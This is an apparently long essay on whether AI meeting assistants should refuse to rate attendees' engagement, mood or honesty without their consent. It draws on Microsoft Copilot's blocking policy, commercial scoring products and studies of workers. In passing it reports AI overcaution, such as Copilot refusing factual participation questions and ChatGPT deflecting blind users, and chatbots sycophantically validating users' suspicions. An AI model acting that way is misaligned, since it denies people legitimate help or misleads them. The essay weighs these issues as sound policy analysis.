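# Should AI assistants refuse to score meeting participants who have not consented?

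## The request: scoring people who did not agree to it

An AI meeting assistant is software that listens to a meeting, or reads its transcript, and answers questions about what happened. Users usually ask about the meeting's business, such as what the group decided or who will send the contract. They can also ask about the people who attended, and opinions differ on whether the assistant should rate attendees who have not agreed to it. Some people think that it should refuse, others that it should answer as it would any other question about the meeting, and others that it should answer under conditions.

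Suppose eight people are on a fifty-minute work call, and an on-screen banner tells them that the company's assistant is transcribing. Afterwards, one of them asks the assistant who was disengaged, how each person felt on a scale of 1 to 10, and whether Martin was honest when he said his part of the project would be ready by the end of the month.

The person typing is the asker, and the other seven, including Martin, are the people scored. The first question is a request for an engagement score (how attentive someone was), the second for a sentiment score (how positive or negative someone felt), and the third for an honesty score (whether someone was telling the truth). A good reason to refuse one of these requests may not justify refusing another.

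The provider is the company that supplies the assistant and decides what the assistant will refuse. The employer is the deployer, meaning it puts the assistant to use and chooses among the settings the provider offers. It also decides who gets promoted. The person asking may be Martin's manager or a junior colleague wondering whether her own presentation went badly, and both could type the same question.

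### Two routes to a score

One way to score participants is to analyze what they said. Speech recognition turns the call's audio into text and labels each line with the speaker's name. When the asker types a question, the assistant sends it, along with the relevant meeting text, to a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next. The model then writes a reply. Microsoft describes this sequence in the documentation for its Copilot assistant. It runs further checks on the reply before the asker sees it, including classifiers that flag unwanted kinds of text. Microsoft also filters the questions and gives the model standing instructions, so a provider can stop a score at several points.

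No step in this process measures a feeling. When asked for a score from 1 to 10, the model writes a number that fits the words in the transcript. If Martin said "fine, let's just do that", the model has only those words, without the sigh or the laugh that came with them. A colleague who listened closely for fifty minutes without speaking looks the same in the transcript as one who was answering email. Microsoft (2025) also warns users that Copilot may answer the same prompt differently at different times.

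The other method analyzes faces or voices. Software finds each face in the video, or isolates each speaker's audio, and extracts measurable features. A model trained on labelled examples converts those features into a category or a number, and the product averages the results over a period of time. Read AI, which sells a meeting assistant, lists inputs that include facial expressions, head movements, body language, the pitch, volume and intonation of speech, and the share of time each person talks. How well either kind of score matches what people feel is contested.

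Whether an assistant should refuse depends partly on when the score is produced. A product that analyzes faces during the call can score everyone continuously, whether or not anybody asks. A language model working from a transcript produces a score when somebody requests one, so the provider can let it write the minutes but have it decline to rate participants. Models that accept audio or video directly make this distinction less clear, because a user can type a question about somebody's tone of voice.

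### What the banner told them

Everyone in the example saw the banner. Microsoft says that in Teams, its program for online meetings and calls, people who call over the internet see a notification that the call is being transcribed, and people who dial in by telephone hear an announcement that it is being recorded. These messages give notice, but opt-in consent would require people to agree first.

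Staying on the call might count as agreeing to the transcript, but it is much harder to read as agreeing to be scored. The banner did not mention scoring, and the asker's questions came later, in a chat that the other seven cannot see. Martin also knew about the transcript, so he could choose his words. The score adds a claim about him that he never made, and he cannot correct it because he does not know it exists.

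Some people are not even notified. In ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that some meeting software does not make clear that a notetaker is present, and that others may be unable to see a participant's personal recording device. Klosowski advises asking everyone for consent before a sensitive meeting. In *AI Meeting Assistants*, Thomas and Pregasen (2026), two lawyers at the firm Holland & Knight, write that attendees should be told the purpose of the recording, how long the company will keep it, and how they can withhold consent or leave.

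The controls in Teams fit this problem poorly because they offer no way to be transcribed without being rated. According to Microsoft's help pages, the organiser decides whether Copilot runs only during the meeting, during and after it, or not at all. Microsoft (2026) also announced a switch, due from mid-September 2026, that lets licensed organisers and presenters turn the AI on or off mid-meeting. Turning it off also stops recording and transcription. So if Martin is neither organiser nor presenter, he has to ask someone else to turn the AI off, which would leave everybody without notes.

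### Description and inference

The assistant can provide much of what the asker wants to know without a score. It can describe what people said or did ("Anna spoke for two minutes") without inferring their inner states ("Anna was bored"). If asked about engagement, it could list how long each person spoke. If asked about feelings, it could report who objected to the plan and in what words. If asked about the deadline, it could quote Martin's sentence alongside the date he gave in an earlier meeting and let the asker decide what the difference means. If Martin said outright that he was worried, repeating that is still description, because he put the feeling into words himself.

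Products do not always separate what participants did from guesses about their attention. Read AI's *What kinds of meeting recommendations does Read make* lists the things its software looks for in a meeting. They include whether a participant had the camera off and whether a participant contributed nothing at all, both of which anyone could check against the recording. The list also includes whether participants "appear visually disengaged", which requires the software to judge attention from appearance. A person looking away from the camera may be reading the document under discussion.

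### Scores already on sale

Read AI's scores come close to what the asker wanted. Its software rates the sentiment and engagement of all attendees, labelling scores above 80 "Good", 70 to 80 "Okay" and below 70 "Poor". The main figures are averages over the whole meeting, but Read AI's *Meeting metrics* also describes a Participant Score for each individual and a live dashboard that shows sentiment and engagement changing during the meeting. For meetings in the EU and the UK, the company relies on verbal cues and does not analyse faces or video. Read AI says users can turn off the sentiment and engagement scores in their account settings, so it is up to the user to act.

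Another app for video calls does almost exactly what the asker's second question describes. It sorts each participant's facial expression into one of eight emotions, converts the result to a number from 0 to 10, and draws a coloured circle beside the face: green for positive, yellow for neutral, red for negative. Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade* describes two other products. MorphCast analyses meeting participants' emotions in real time and has an extension for Zoom, and Aware monitors employees' Slack messages for "sentiment and toxicity".

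Text-based scoring is on the market too. LeadCenter's *AI Meeting Analytics Overview* describes a tool that rates the overall emotional tone of recorded and transcribed calls as positive, neutral or negative and explains what influenced the rating. A separate panel shows who spoke and for how long.

None of these displays scores honesty. Someone would put the question about Martin's deadline to a general-purpose assistant, which has no fixed list of metrics and will attempt most things unless somebody has taught it not to. There is still commercial pressure towards evaluation. Thomas and Pregasen warn that speaking time, speed of speech and sentiment can feed into employees' engagement scores and performance ratings. They advise companies to disable such features unless there is a documented need and staff have had proper notice.

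### Microsoft's block

Microsoft has moved in the opposite direction, in stages. Copilot in Teams used to answer questions about how people felt. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings*, written for administrators, explains that Copilot analysed participants' spoken words to infer emotions, make evaluations and discuss personal traits. As late as September 2025, a Microsoft help page encouraged a mild form of this by suggesting that users ask "What was the mood of the meeting?" and what each participant had been most excited about.

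By then administrators could already block such answers. Cloudscout (2024) reproduces Microsoft's notice MC916990, which scheduled the rollout for early November to early December 2024. An administrator could name a group of users for whom Copilot would decline to make inferences or evaluations about people, and those users could not lift the restriction. The setting was off by default, and turning it on required sending a command to a programming interface. The early instructions swapped the values "true" and "false", which Microsoft corrected in December.

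A more serious weakness was that the setting restricted the person asking, as Microsoft explains in its developer documentation. If the employer had put Martin in the restricted group, he could no longer ask how his colleagues felt, but any colleague outside the group could still ask about him. Office 365 for IT Pros tested the setting by asking who had made the most positive contribution to a conversation. Copilot declined when a restricted participant asked but answered when an unrestricted one did. The setting therefore protected the people being scored only if the administrator had applied it to everyone who might ask about them.

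The block also covered questions that need no inference. Besides refusing to say whether somebody was happy, Copilot would not answer "is Tony participating in this meeting", even though the speaking times could show whether he was.

Copilot seems to have been refusing more widely than the group setting alone would explain. In *M365 Copilot Mood Assessment Feature*, a February 2025 thread on Microsoft's user forum, Lakbrady (2025) asked why Copilot would not answer the mood question that the help page recommended. According to the post, Copilot had replied that it could not assess the mood of the meeting but could give factual information about discussions and decisions. Perhaps an administrator had put Lakbrady in a restricted group, or perhaps another filter was at work. Microsoft has confirmed that Copilot contains a "Workplace Harm filter", which it introduced in dialogue with works councils,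 the bodies that represent employees inside companies. Microsoft says the filter is meant to help stop the models from drawing conclusions or making judgements about employees from workplace communications. Privacy Company, reporting on an assessment for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, complained that there was too little information about the filter and no option to disable or adjust it.

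In March 2026 Microsoft took this choice away from administrators. *Teams Suppresses Sentiments in Meeting Chats* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes the notice they received, MC1246010, which Microsoft published on 6 March. As the company replaced the separate Copilot inside Teams meetings with its general Microsoft 365 Copilot, it extended the block from chosen groups to all users. Copilot now declines prompts that call for opinions, emotions, evaluations or judgements about participants. Microsoft cites its Responsible AI Principles, under which it blocks generated text that evaluates workers' performance or judges human emotion. It scheduled the old setting for retirement on 19 March, since administrators had nothing left to configure.

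That reason concerns the subject of the question, with no mention of consent. As described, the block applies even when every member of a team has agreed to be scored, so it is stricter than a default refusal, which would end once they consented.

The block still appears to be in place. A later Microsoft notice about Copilot in Teams, updated on 11 September 2026 and copied in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), describes new audio controls but doesn't mention a return of sentiment answers. By September 2026, Microsoft had also removed the mood question from its help page on Copilot in meetings. These omissions are weak evidence, but both suggest that the block remains. The help page still suggests asking how a named participant responded to a proposal and where the holes in that participant's argument are. So although Copilot won't give an assessment of Martin, an asker can still get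 a critique of Martin's case for the new deadline.

Copilot in Teams worked from speech-to-text and transcripts, so Microsoft blocked inference from words alone. The European ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover this, because it applies only to inferences from biometric data such as the face and the voice. Microsoft's block also applies to only one product. The underlying models include versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, which other products also use. Someone with a copy of the transcript can paste it into a different assistant and ask the three questions again.

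## The case for refusing by default

Microsoft gave little explanation for blocking these questions, but campaigners had already set out reasons in 2022, in a dispute over a Zoom product. That April, Zoom announced Zoom IQ, a tool that analyses sales calls after they end. It gives salespeople measures such as engagement and patience, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zoom’s New AI Tool Spurs Criticism From Privacy Rights Groups* (2022). In May, 28 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked Zoom's chief executive to abandon the tool.

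Fight for the Future's *Letter to Zoom on Emotion Analysis Software* (2022) makes five charges. It calls the technology pseudoscience, because faces often do not show what people feel, and discriminatory, because the software assumes that everyone uses the same expressions, voice patterns and body language. It also calls the technology manipulative, since Zoom was already marketing sentiment analysis as a way to close deals faster. The letter warns that hackers and governments would seek the intimate data collected, and that employers and schools could punish people for "expressing the wrong emotions". This last charge matters most to Martin if his manager is the one asking.

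The letter's signatories wanted Zoom to drop the feature altogether and did not mention consent. Some of them objected even to accurate scores. In a Fight for the Future (2022) press release, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, said that emotion recognition had no place in work meetings "even if it did work". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that employers should be concerned with how people perform in their jobs, and that people should choose which feelings to disclose.

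EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) addresses consent in its response to the Dutch data protection authority, which had asked how to interpret the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. EPIC wrote that workers often do not know the software is running, and that those who do are unlikely to understand it or be in a position to refuse. It added that harms to privacy and autonomy exist "regardless of the efficacy of the product". EPIC opposed any exceptions to the ban, even for medical or safety uses, and argued for banning emotion recognition in all other settings too. It counts text among the inputs to emotion recognition, so its objections extend to scores from a transcript.

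Both documents concentrate on emotion. Engagement comes up in connection with Zoom IQ's own metric and in EPIC's examples from schools, such as classroom cameras in China that reportedly labelled pupils "focused" if they looked at the board and "distracted" if they rifled through their desks. EPIC deals with honesty only briefly. It says in a footnote that studies have debunked eye movement as a reliable sign of lying, and in the main text that nobody can measure criminal intent from the outside.

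### The argument in four premises

Neither group had in mind an assistant answering a typed question, so the argument for a default refusal takes some assembling. It runs roughly like this:

1. The scores are unreliable. Words, faces and voices do not dependably show what people felt, whether they were paying attention or whether they were lying.
2. The people scored have no say. They did not agree to the score, usually do not know about it and cannot correct it.
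3. The asker, or the employer, has power over them.
4. A refusal costs the asker little, because the assistant can still report what people said and did, and the asker can go and talk to them.

So the assistant should decline to score people unless they have agreed to it.

Executives at companies that sell the technology have conceded parts of this. In 2022 Patrick Ehlen, a vice-president at Uniphore, told Raconteur that no AI system could read a person's internal emotional state with high accuracy, though he thought it could help a salesperson notice when a customer's finance chief seemed interested. Gorish Aggarwal, chief executive of Sybill, a similar company, advised against using its product on internal calls or wherever one side has power over the other. Both were talking about 2022 software that analysed faces and behaviour, so Ehlen's remark is weak evidence of how well a current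 language model reads a transcript, but Aggarwal's advice would apply however good the model was.

Some evidence also suggests that people who accept a recording attach conditions to it. In *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, researchers asked 41 people whether they would agree to a recording if the company deleted it after processing and used it for nothing else. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the median answer was 1. The question didn't mention scoring, but scoring participants would be a further use of the recording, which those conditions ruled out.

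### Which premises the conclusion needs

The case for refusing can hold even if the scores are reliable. A wrong score misrepresents Martin, but a correct one would still expose something he chose to keep to himself, and Leufer and EPIC object to both. However, refusing to give accurate scores would deprive askers of something useful. This matters most for scores of honesty. If an assistant could tell whether Martin believed his own deadline, everyone whose work depended on that deadline would have a good reason to ask.

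The person asking may also have no power over the people being scored, as when a junior colleague wonders whether her presentation went badly. However, the assistant may not know who she is or what she'll do with the answer, and she can forward it to somebody who does have power. Refusing by default is justified if the danger is common enough, even if some requests don't carry it.

The case for refusing by default depends more on participants having no say. If Martin freely agrees to be scored, a default refusal no longer applies to him. But an employer's power makes free agreement doubtful. EPIC says that power makes consent "virtually impossible" in schools, and it describes workers who give up information because they feel they must to keep their jobs. If the same is true of all workplaces, that supports a complete ban, which is what EPIC wants and is close to what Microsoft built. A default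 refusal makes sense only if at least some employees can say no without suffering for it.

The conclusion also depends on askers losing little when an assistant refuses, and the evidence for that is thin. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), an AI co-host told people running meetings that some participants had not felt comfortable expressing themselves. The hosts mostly ignored this or explained it away. One said that the quiet person would have spoken up if they had something to say. That might mean askers lose little when an assistant withholds such judgements. But these hosts had not asked for the feedback, and the researchers wondered whether the hosts had correctly sensed that it did not match the meeting. Someone who asks an assistant for such a judgement probably wants it more than these hosts did.

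EPIC argues that less invasive methods usually exist. An employer worried about drowsy drivers can limit their hours or detect swerving instead of reading their emotions. The equivalent in a meeting is to ask Martin what could delay his part of the project.

A refusal also has to cover more than numerical scores. EPIC gives the example of Retorio, which sells AI coaching for customer-service staff. Retorio says EU law does not apply to its product because the AI only checks facial expressions, but the product also suggests what emotions other people might see in them. A meeting assistant could similarly decline to rate Martin's honesty and then say that many listeners would find his answer evasive.

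### What workers report

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their emotions, and most of these six dealt with the public. The other nine had to imagine such software, based on the monitoring they already experienced. If a workplace had video cameras, for example, the interviewer asked the worker to suppose that the cameras could also detect moods.

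Much of what they described was emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. A customer service representative said the software prompted her to smile more when she was not perky enough. A teacher whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons learned to control both, partly to hide her disagreement with a lesson plan. She said teachers who did not express themselves "the right way" heard that they might not be rehired. Eventually she felt she was not allowed to have negative feelings at work, even hidden ones.

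Some accounts involved more serious consequences. A healthcare aide described a colleague who felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain the negative emotions the software had reported. Her employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. A call-centre worker said managers began to doubt a colleague after a performance review, based partly on video tracking, suggested dissatisfaction with the job. The employer had asked staff to consent to the tracking, but they understood that they had to sign the form to keep their jobs.

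These accounts come from a small group of workers, and some are second-hand. They are good evidence that such things happen, but not of how often. Roemmich and colleagues say their results may not hold for workers in general, particularly in jobs where nobody normally manages people's emotions.

A larger study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, is almost entirely about what people expect from the technology. It analysed written answers from 395 US adults, with extra participants from groups such as people of colour and people with experience of mental illness. Everyone first rated scenarios in which an employer used emotion AI for a purpose that might help them, yet about 32% saw no benefit to themselves. Just over half (50.9%) worried about privacy, and 36% expected the technology to make wrong inferences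 that employers would take at face value. A third feared unfair decisions about matters such as dismissal or promotion. However, 30.6% thought the technology might help employers notice who needed support.

In answers to broad questions about benefits and risks, 7.6% volunteered that they would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the software. That looks low compared with the interviews, but the figure doesn't measure how many would have said yes to a direct question. One disabled participant expected to spend a "massive amount of energy" on masking (imitating the behaviour other people expect), even when alone in the office.

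For *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (2023), Boyd and Andalibi read 86 US patent applications for systems that recognise workers' or job candidates' emotions. Nearly half could use text as input. Seven applications were specifically for meetings, two claimed to detect lies, and 23 described actions that could directly affect someone's employment. Under one, employers would use the results to decide whom to lay off and whom to promote.

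Boyd and Andalibi argue that such systems would create extra emotional labour, because workers would have to look right both to the people around them and to the software. The burden would be heaviest for groups the software misreads most often. They call this reasoned prediction ethical speculation and ask for studies of workers to test it.

It is also unclear how many people already work under these systems. EPIC writes that over 50% of large US employers had adopted emotion recognition by 2023. Both Roemmich et al. and Boyd and Andalibi give a very similar figure, but as an industry forecast for 2024, which makes EPIC's number less certain.

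One experiment complicates the case for refusing by default. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do production tasks in a workplace built inside the video game Minecraft, under a human manager, an AI manager or a mixture of the two. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but this did not hurt workers' motivation or sense of fairness. Workers also reacted less emotionally to its evaluations than to a human's.

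The result does not contradict the interviews, because the AI was rating performance rather than feelings, but it does suggest that people may mind being rated by a machine less than they expect to. Dong and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because muted reactions can let an employer treat people badly without the usual protests. If they are right, a lack of complaints about an assistant's scores would be poor evidence that the scores are harmless.

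### Speaking for the record

People may also change what they say in a meeting when they expect software to process it. In Barry's *When AI Attends Every Meeting, What Effect Does it Have?*, Alex Dukhovny of the communications firm Intratem says that workers learn to drop keywords into the conversation so that they appear in the summary. Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* says that company leaders' biggest concern about recorded meetings is a loss of candour. Both claims are informed opinion given without measurements.

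In a survey by Fellow.ai, which sells an AI notetaker, 84% of respondents said they change how they speak when they know one is present, according to Shadow AI Watch. In a Software Finder survey of 1,000 full-time professionals, only 15% said they felt uncomfortable in meetings where AI was taking notes. Both findings could be true, since people can choose their words carefully without feeling uncomfortable, and Fellow.ai described the change as awareness.

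Smaller studies give more detail. In *Are We On Track?* (2025), an AI interjected during meetings to make participants reflect on their goals. Six of 11 participants feared that it would judge them and call them out for straying off topic. The worry was strongest among staff who did not manage anyone. *I, Robot?* (2025) includes the diary of one person who used an AI speech aid that logged every word. Within two weeks the user was avoiding certain words and phrases, and once went back to an old notes app to complain about a neighbour. This is a single case from outside the workplace, but the diary shows self-censorship developing over time, which a one-off survey cannot.

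Fortune (2026), however, reports a study by Read AI and Rebecca Hinds, an expert on organisational behaviour, in which junior staff spoke nearly as much as managers in recorded meetings, and women participated 9% more than men. Read AI has a commercial interest in that result, and its software can measure speaking time only in meetings where it is used. People can also speak more while being less candid. Even *Confluence for 5.8.26* (2026), a newsletter that argues recording makes people feel less safe to speak openly, describes the research on transcription as "emergent".

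Almost all of this evidence concerns recording, and none of it separates the effect of being recorded from the effect of being scored, so its support for refusing is limited. If Martin speaks carefully because a transcript exists, he will still do so when the assistant refuses to score him. Refusing could reduce only the caution that comes from expecting a score.

### One question from a colleague

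Some of these findings don't apply when the asker wants one answer about one call, because the workers were describing, or imagining, employers who monitored them all the time. The prompts to smile, the exhaustion and the teacher's feeling that she could not even be annoyed all came from knowing that the software was always on. Martin doesn't know about the score, so he can't wear himself out performing for it.

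Other findings apply even without constant monitoring. A social worker whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed did not mind being asked how she felt, because she could choose whether to answer. She objected to software inferring her feelings from her writing or her body's responses, and her objection about writing also applies to a single question about a transcript. A manufacturing team lead said that people often thought she was upset when she was happy. She feared that software would make the same mistake and worried about what everybody would then think of her. One wrong answer could create that false impression, especially if the person asking trusts it. In *Are We On Track?*, six participants at first accepted the AI's account of their meeting's goals and noticed the discrepancies only after further questioning.

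The interview closest to the asker's situation was with an audit manager who liked the idea of emotion AI. She remembered having to dismiss a woman without cause, and thought the technology would have given the company "concrete data" to "build a case". She imagined using it as needed rather than for constant monitoring. A manager with old transcripts and a general-purpose assistant could now try to build such a case in an afternoon.

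If Martin's employer tried to lift the default refusal by asking everyone to agree to scoring, he might feel that he had to sign, as the call-centre staff felt they had to sign their consent form. A colleague's question doesn't put him under that pressure.

If staff know that the assistant will rate them for any colleague at any time, they may start performing for it in every meeting, even if hardly anybody asks. They have less reason to do so if they know it will refuse. This would favour one rule for everyone over case-by-case judgement, because people can rely on a rule before they speak. The argument is plausible, but none of these studies compared staff whose assistant answers requests for ratings with staff whose assistant refuses them.

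## The case for answering

People who want the assistant to answer can argue that the questions are ordinary. Everyone on the call was judging everyone else's mood without asking permission. The junior colleague could ask a teammate afterwards whether Martin had sounded sure of that date, and neither of them would be doing anything strange. Colleagues have to work out who is annoyed and whose promises they can rely on.

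She also heard the call and can open the transcript, so a model that reads the same text gives her an interpretation rather than access to something Martin kept from her. Software that analyses faces or voices is different, because it may pick up things no listener would notice. For her, a model's reading of the transcript is much like a teammate's. It might still wrong Martin where a teammate's would not, but that is a separate moral question.

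A refusal treats her question as misconduct because somebody else asking it might be building a case against a colleague. It also leaves her with whatever opinion of Martin she had when the call ended, which may be unfair to him. Perhaps she took his short answers for hostility. An assistant could point out that he accepted two of her three suggestions and might have been in a hurry. If that changes her mind, Martin benefits from the answer too.

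### Evidence from meetings

The best evidence that this kind of feedback helps comes from *AffectiveSpotlight* (2021), in which Murali, Hernandez and colleagues built a Teams bot that analyses the faces of an audience during an online talk. The bot detects nods, smiles and furrowed brows (a rough sign of confusion), among other things, and adds up a weighted score for each listener over 15 seconds. It then shows the presenter live video of the listener with the highest score, but doesn't show anyone the score or a label.

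The researchers tested the bot on 117 people in 14 groups. One person in each group gave three short talks, one with the bot, one with a version that picked faces at random and one with ordinary Teams. On a 7-point scale, presenters rated how easy it was to see the audience's non-verbal feedback at 5.87 with the bot, 4.71 with random faces and 5.00 with ordinary Teams. They also spoke longer with the bot, about 264 seconds on average, compared with 202 with random faces and 207 with ordinary Teams.

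Audiences did not rate the talks any better when presenters used the bot, but the presenters' own ratings of how engaging they had been came closer to what the audience thought. This gives some support to the idea that software can correct a mistaken impression, although the presenters corrected it themselves by looking at people. The correction could also mislead, since the bot showed only 40% of the listeners, compared with 87% for the random version. One listener complained that the presenter kept joking because one or two people found it funny.

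The listeners had joined a paid study and kept their cameras on, but the researchers did not tell them how the bot worked, to keep their reactions consistent. The listeners had therefore agreed to take part without knowingly agreeing to the analysis. Murali and colleagues write that in real use, the analysis should require the audience's acceptance. They also left out emotion labels, partly to limit the damage from wrong classifications. Their result is a good argument for showing the junior colleague how people reacted to her presentation, but a much weaker one for giving her a list of scores.

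*MeetingCoach* (Samrose, McDuff and colleagues, 2021) describes a dashboard that participants opened after a meeting. It showed who had spoken and when, what questions came up, and when people nodded or shook their heads. It also estimated sentiment from facial expressions. Each person could see their own sentiment and the group's, but not a named colleague's.

Eight teams with 49 members let the researchers record 28 of their regular meetings over four weeks. Afterwards, 23 people rated the dashboard on a 7-point scale. They agreed that it would make them more aware of behaviour in meetings (5.45) and make meetings more inclusive (5.23), but were less sure that it would make meetings more effective (4.45). These ratings were predictions by people who had used the dashboard once, and the study had no comparison group.

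Participants found the video, the speaking turns and the participation figures most useful, all of which are records of what happened. They found the sentiment readings less useful, as these stayed neutral most of the time, and one participant pointed out that people who were just being serious might be rated as negative.

Samrose and colleagues recruited only teams in which every member agreed to take part. They still warned that people might feel pressured to join, and that employers might use the data in performance evaluations. Nobody in the study was in Martin's position, with a colleague reading a mood score he had not agreed to. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-Verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (2026) is about a newer tool, Novecs, which works during the call but is also for people who want to manage how they come across.

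The AI co-host in *Observe, Ask, Intervene* went further and asked people before it acted on a guess about them. In that lab study, seven of the 12 groups had the co-host. Their members rated their meetings higher than members of the other groups did, even though hosts mostly dismissed the co-host's critical feedback. Participants preferred that the software ask them rather than step in by itself. This study, too, found a benefit where people had some say in what the software concluded.

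### The vendors' argument

Microsoft sells Teams, and its research arm employed most of the people behind AffectiveSpotlight and MeetingCoach, so the two papers are also a careful statement of the industry's case. Vendors argue that video calls remove cues people would have in a room, and that software can restore some of them. Murali and colleagues surveyed 175 technology workers, 83% of whom said they missed relevant audience feedback when presenting online. Samrose and colleagues surveyed another 120, of whom 55% found social signals harder to understand in online meetings than face to face.

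There is also a business case. Samrose and colleagues cite a survey of 4,425 people at a technology company in which effective online meetings tended to be inclusive, and mention a "large potential financial benefit" for companies that can achieve both. Zoom made a more direct business claim, promising faster deals. Samrose and colleagues also compare such tools to "prosthetics" that let people do what they otherwise could not, though they admit that people might come to depend on them.

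The loss that the vendors describe seems real, but workers may not want sentiment scores to make up for it. In the same survey of 120 people, participants objected to including sentiment in the tool. Some doubted that AI could judge it or thought it too subjective, some didn't want to share their own data or see other people's, and others couldn't think of a use for it. Microsoft, one of the main companies to make the industry's case, has since blocked such answers in Copilot, which suggests that it wasn't persuaded.

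### Askers who cannot read the room

The accessibility case is stronger. The claim that everyone judges moods in meetings leaves out people who find this hard. An assistant may give them what their colleagues pick up without trying.

In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic people to talk to two chatbots about their own communication problems at work. One ran on the language model GPT-4, and the other was a graduate student pretending to be a chatbot. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4, and the group's average helpfulness rating was 5.75 out of 7 for GPT-4 and 4.2 for the student.

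Their reasons had a lot to do with the lack of good alternatives. All 11 had struggled with ambiguity at work, and coworkers or supervisors had judged them when they asked for more clarity. Five said they had no resources to rely on for this kind of help. One of them said the chatbot would probably be "the only thing I can trust" at her workplace.

Jang and colleagues' participants wanted advice on many kinds of problems. Haroon and Dogar (2024), in *TwIPS*, tested something closer to the asker's second question. They gave eight autistic participants a texting app in which GPT-4 explained the tone and meaning of incoming messages, including sarcasm and emojis. Participants liked this feature best, rating their desire to keep using it 6.25 out of 7 on average. One participant could not tell whether the person texting was being passive-aggressive, and did not want to ask in case that made things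 worse.

Ben was not a real person, however. He followed a script in the first half of the study, and in the second half GPT-4 wrote his messages as well as explaining them. Participants rated the explanations 6.5 out of 7 for accuracy, but no human sender could say what the messages had meant, so the study is weak evidence that the help is correct. It is still good evidence that people want this help.

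People also do this outside the laboratory. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr. Some users pasted in confusing messages to understand the intent behind them. One used ChatGPT when faced with manipulation, "especially subtle gaslighting", which is similar to asking whether Martin was honest.

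A blanket refusal would take this help away, and the usual alternatives don't replace it. If the assistant quotes Martin's "fine, let's just do that", it only repeats the sentence that an autistic asker couldn't interpret. If it tells her to ask him, it sends her into a conversation that some of these workers have learned to dread. The argument for refusing by default assumed that a refusal does the asker little harm, which is wrong in her case.

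An exception for people who say that they are disabled would miss most of those who need it, because they wouldn't tell the assistant about their disability. Only two of Jang and colleagues' participants told the chatbot that they were autistic, and disclosing autism at work can put a job at risk.

The assistant would also be scoring disabled people. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) raises the possibility that emotion software will misread autistic people, and people whose facial movement is limited by a stroke or Parkinson's disease. Martin may be one of them. For *Workplace Ambiguity and Technology Support for Autistic and IDD Workers* (2026), Curry, Singh and colleagues interviewed 11 caregivers of workers with autism or intellectual and developmental disabilities (IDD). The caregivers wanted tools that would make hidden expectations clear, but the researchers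 warn that the same tools can expose workers to surveillance by their employer. They argue that such tools should be accountable to the worker. A tool that lets an autistic employee privately ask about one remark fits that principle much better than a dashboard for managers does.

### Blind participants

*AI-Powered Assistive Technologies for Visual Impairment* (2025) points out that blind people miss facial expressions and body language in social settings. A sighted colleague can see them by looking at the screen. Direct evidence about colleagues' faces in meetings is scarce, so most of the case relies on evidence from similar uses.

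When Facebook developed automatic photo descriptions for blind users, face recognition was among the features they requested most. According to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021), the company held it back to protect other users' privacy, and later named people only if they had opted in. A default refusal to score meeting participants would similarly hold back something users want out of concern for third parties.

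They do not all want the same thing, though. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports on people who used Be My AI, an app that describes images. Its examples of emotion concern animals. One participant wanted less "editorializing" and "only the facts". Another liked having her dog's expression described, as long as she could change the description.

An assistant could refuse every score and still help the first of these users by reporting that Martin frowned when Anna named the date. If it refused to comment on faces at all, a blind participant would know less than everybody else on the call. A refusal that suggested she watch the recording and decide for herself would repeat a mistake described in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), where ChatGPT sometimes told blind participants to check something with their own eyes or suggested asking a sighted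 person.

### Is it really a second opinion?

One of the participants in Jang and colleagues' study described the chatbot as a place to get a "second opinion". This is the benefit of answering that Martin might share with the asker, and it depends on the assistant making different mistakes from hers.

For example, suppose that Martin is as likely to have been annoyed as not, and that the asker and the assistant each judge this correctly 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%. When they agree, they are therefore right about 84% of the time (49 cases out of 58). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, which is also useful to know because the asker should then be less confident.

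Suppose the assistant just repeats whatever her question implied. It always agrees with her, and she is still right only 70% of the time. She feels surer with no better reason, and Martin is worse off than if she had never asked.

Chatbots have shown some of this tendency. In the posts Ma and colleagues studied, users warned each other that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you", and the researchers describe it treating people's speculation as fact. Curry and colleagues, several of whom also worked on that study, note reports that chatbots can validate an interpretation instead of testing it. A user who asks "Why was Martin so evasive?" invites that kind of answer. "What could Martin have meant?" is safer, but someone who already suspects him is less likely to ask it.

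A model may also introduce errors of its own. Jang and colleagues had a counsellor who coaches autistic job-seekers review the advice. She called one piece of it "perfect", but noticed that GPT-4's advice tended to assume difficult conversations would go well. That optimism might help someone who always fears the worst, but it would leave someone who had missed a real warning worse off. GPT-4 also tended to make assumptions about the background to a problem, whereas the student asked follow-up questions. Most participants preferred the quick reply, even though skipping those questions made the advice riskier. The study used a 2023 model, and newer ones may behave differently.

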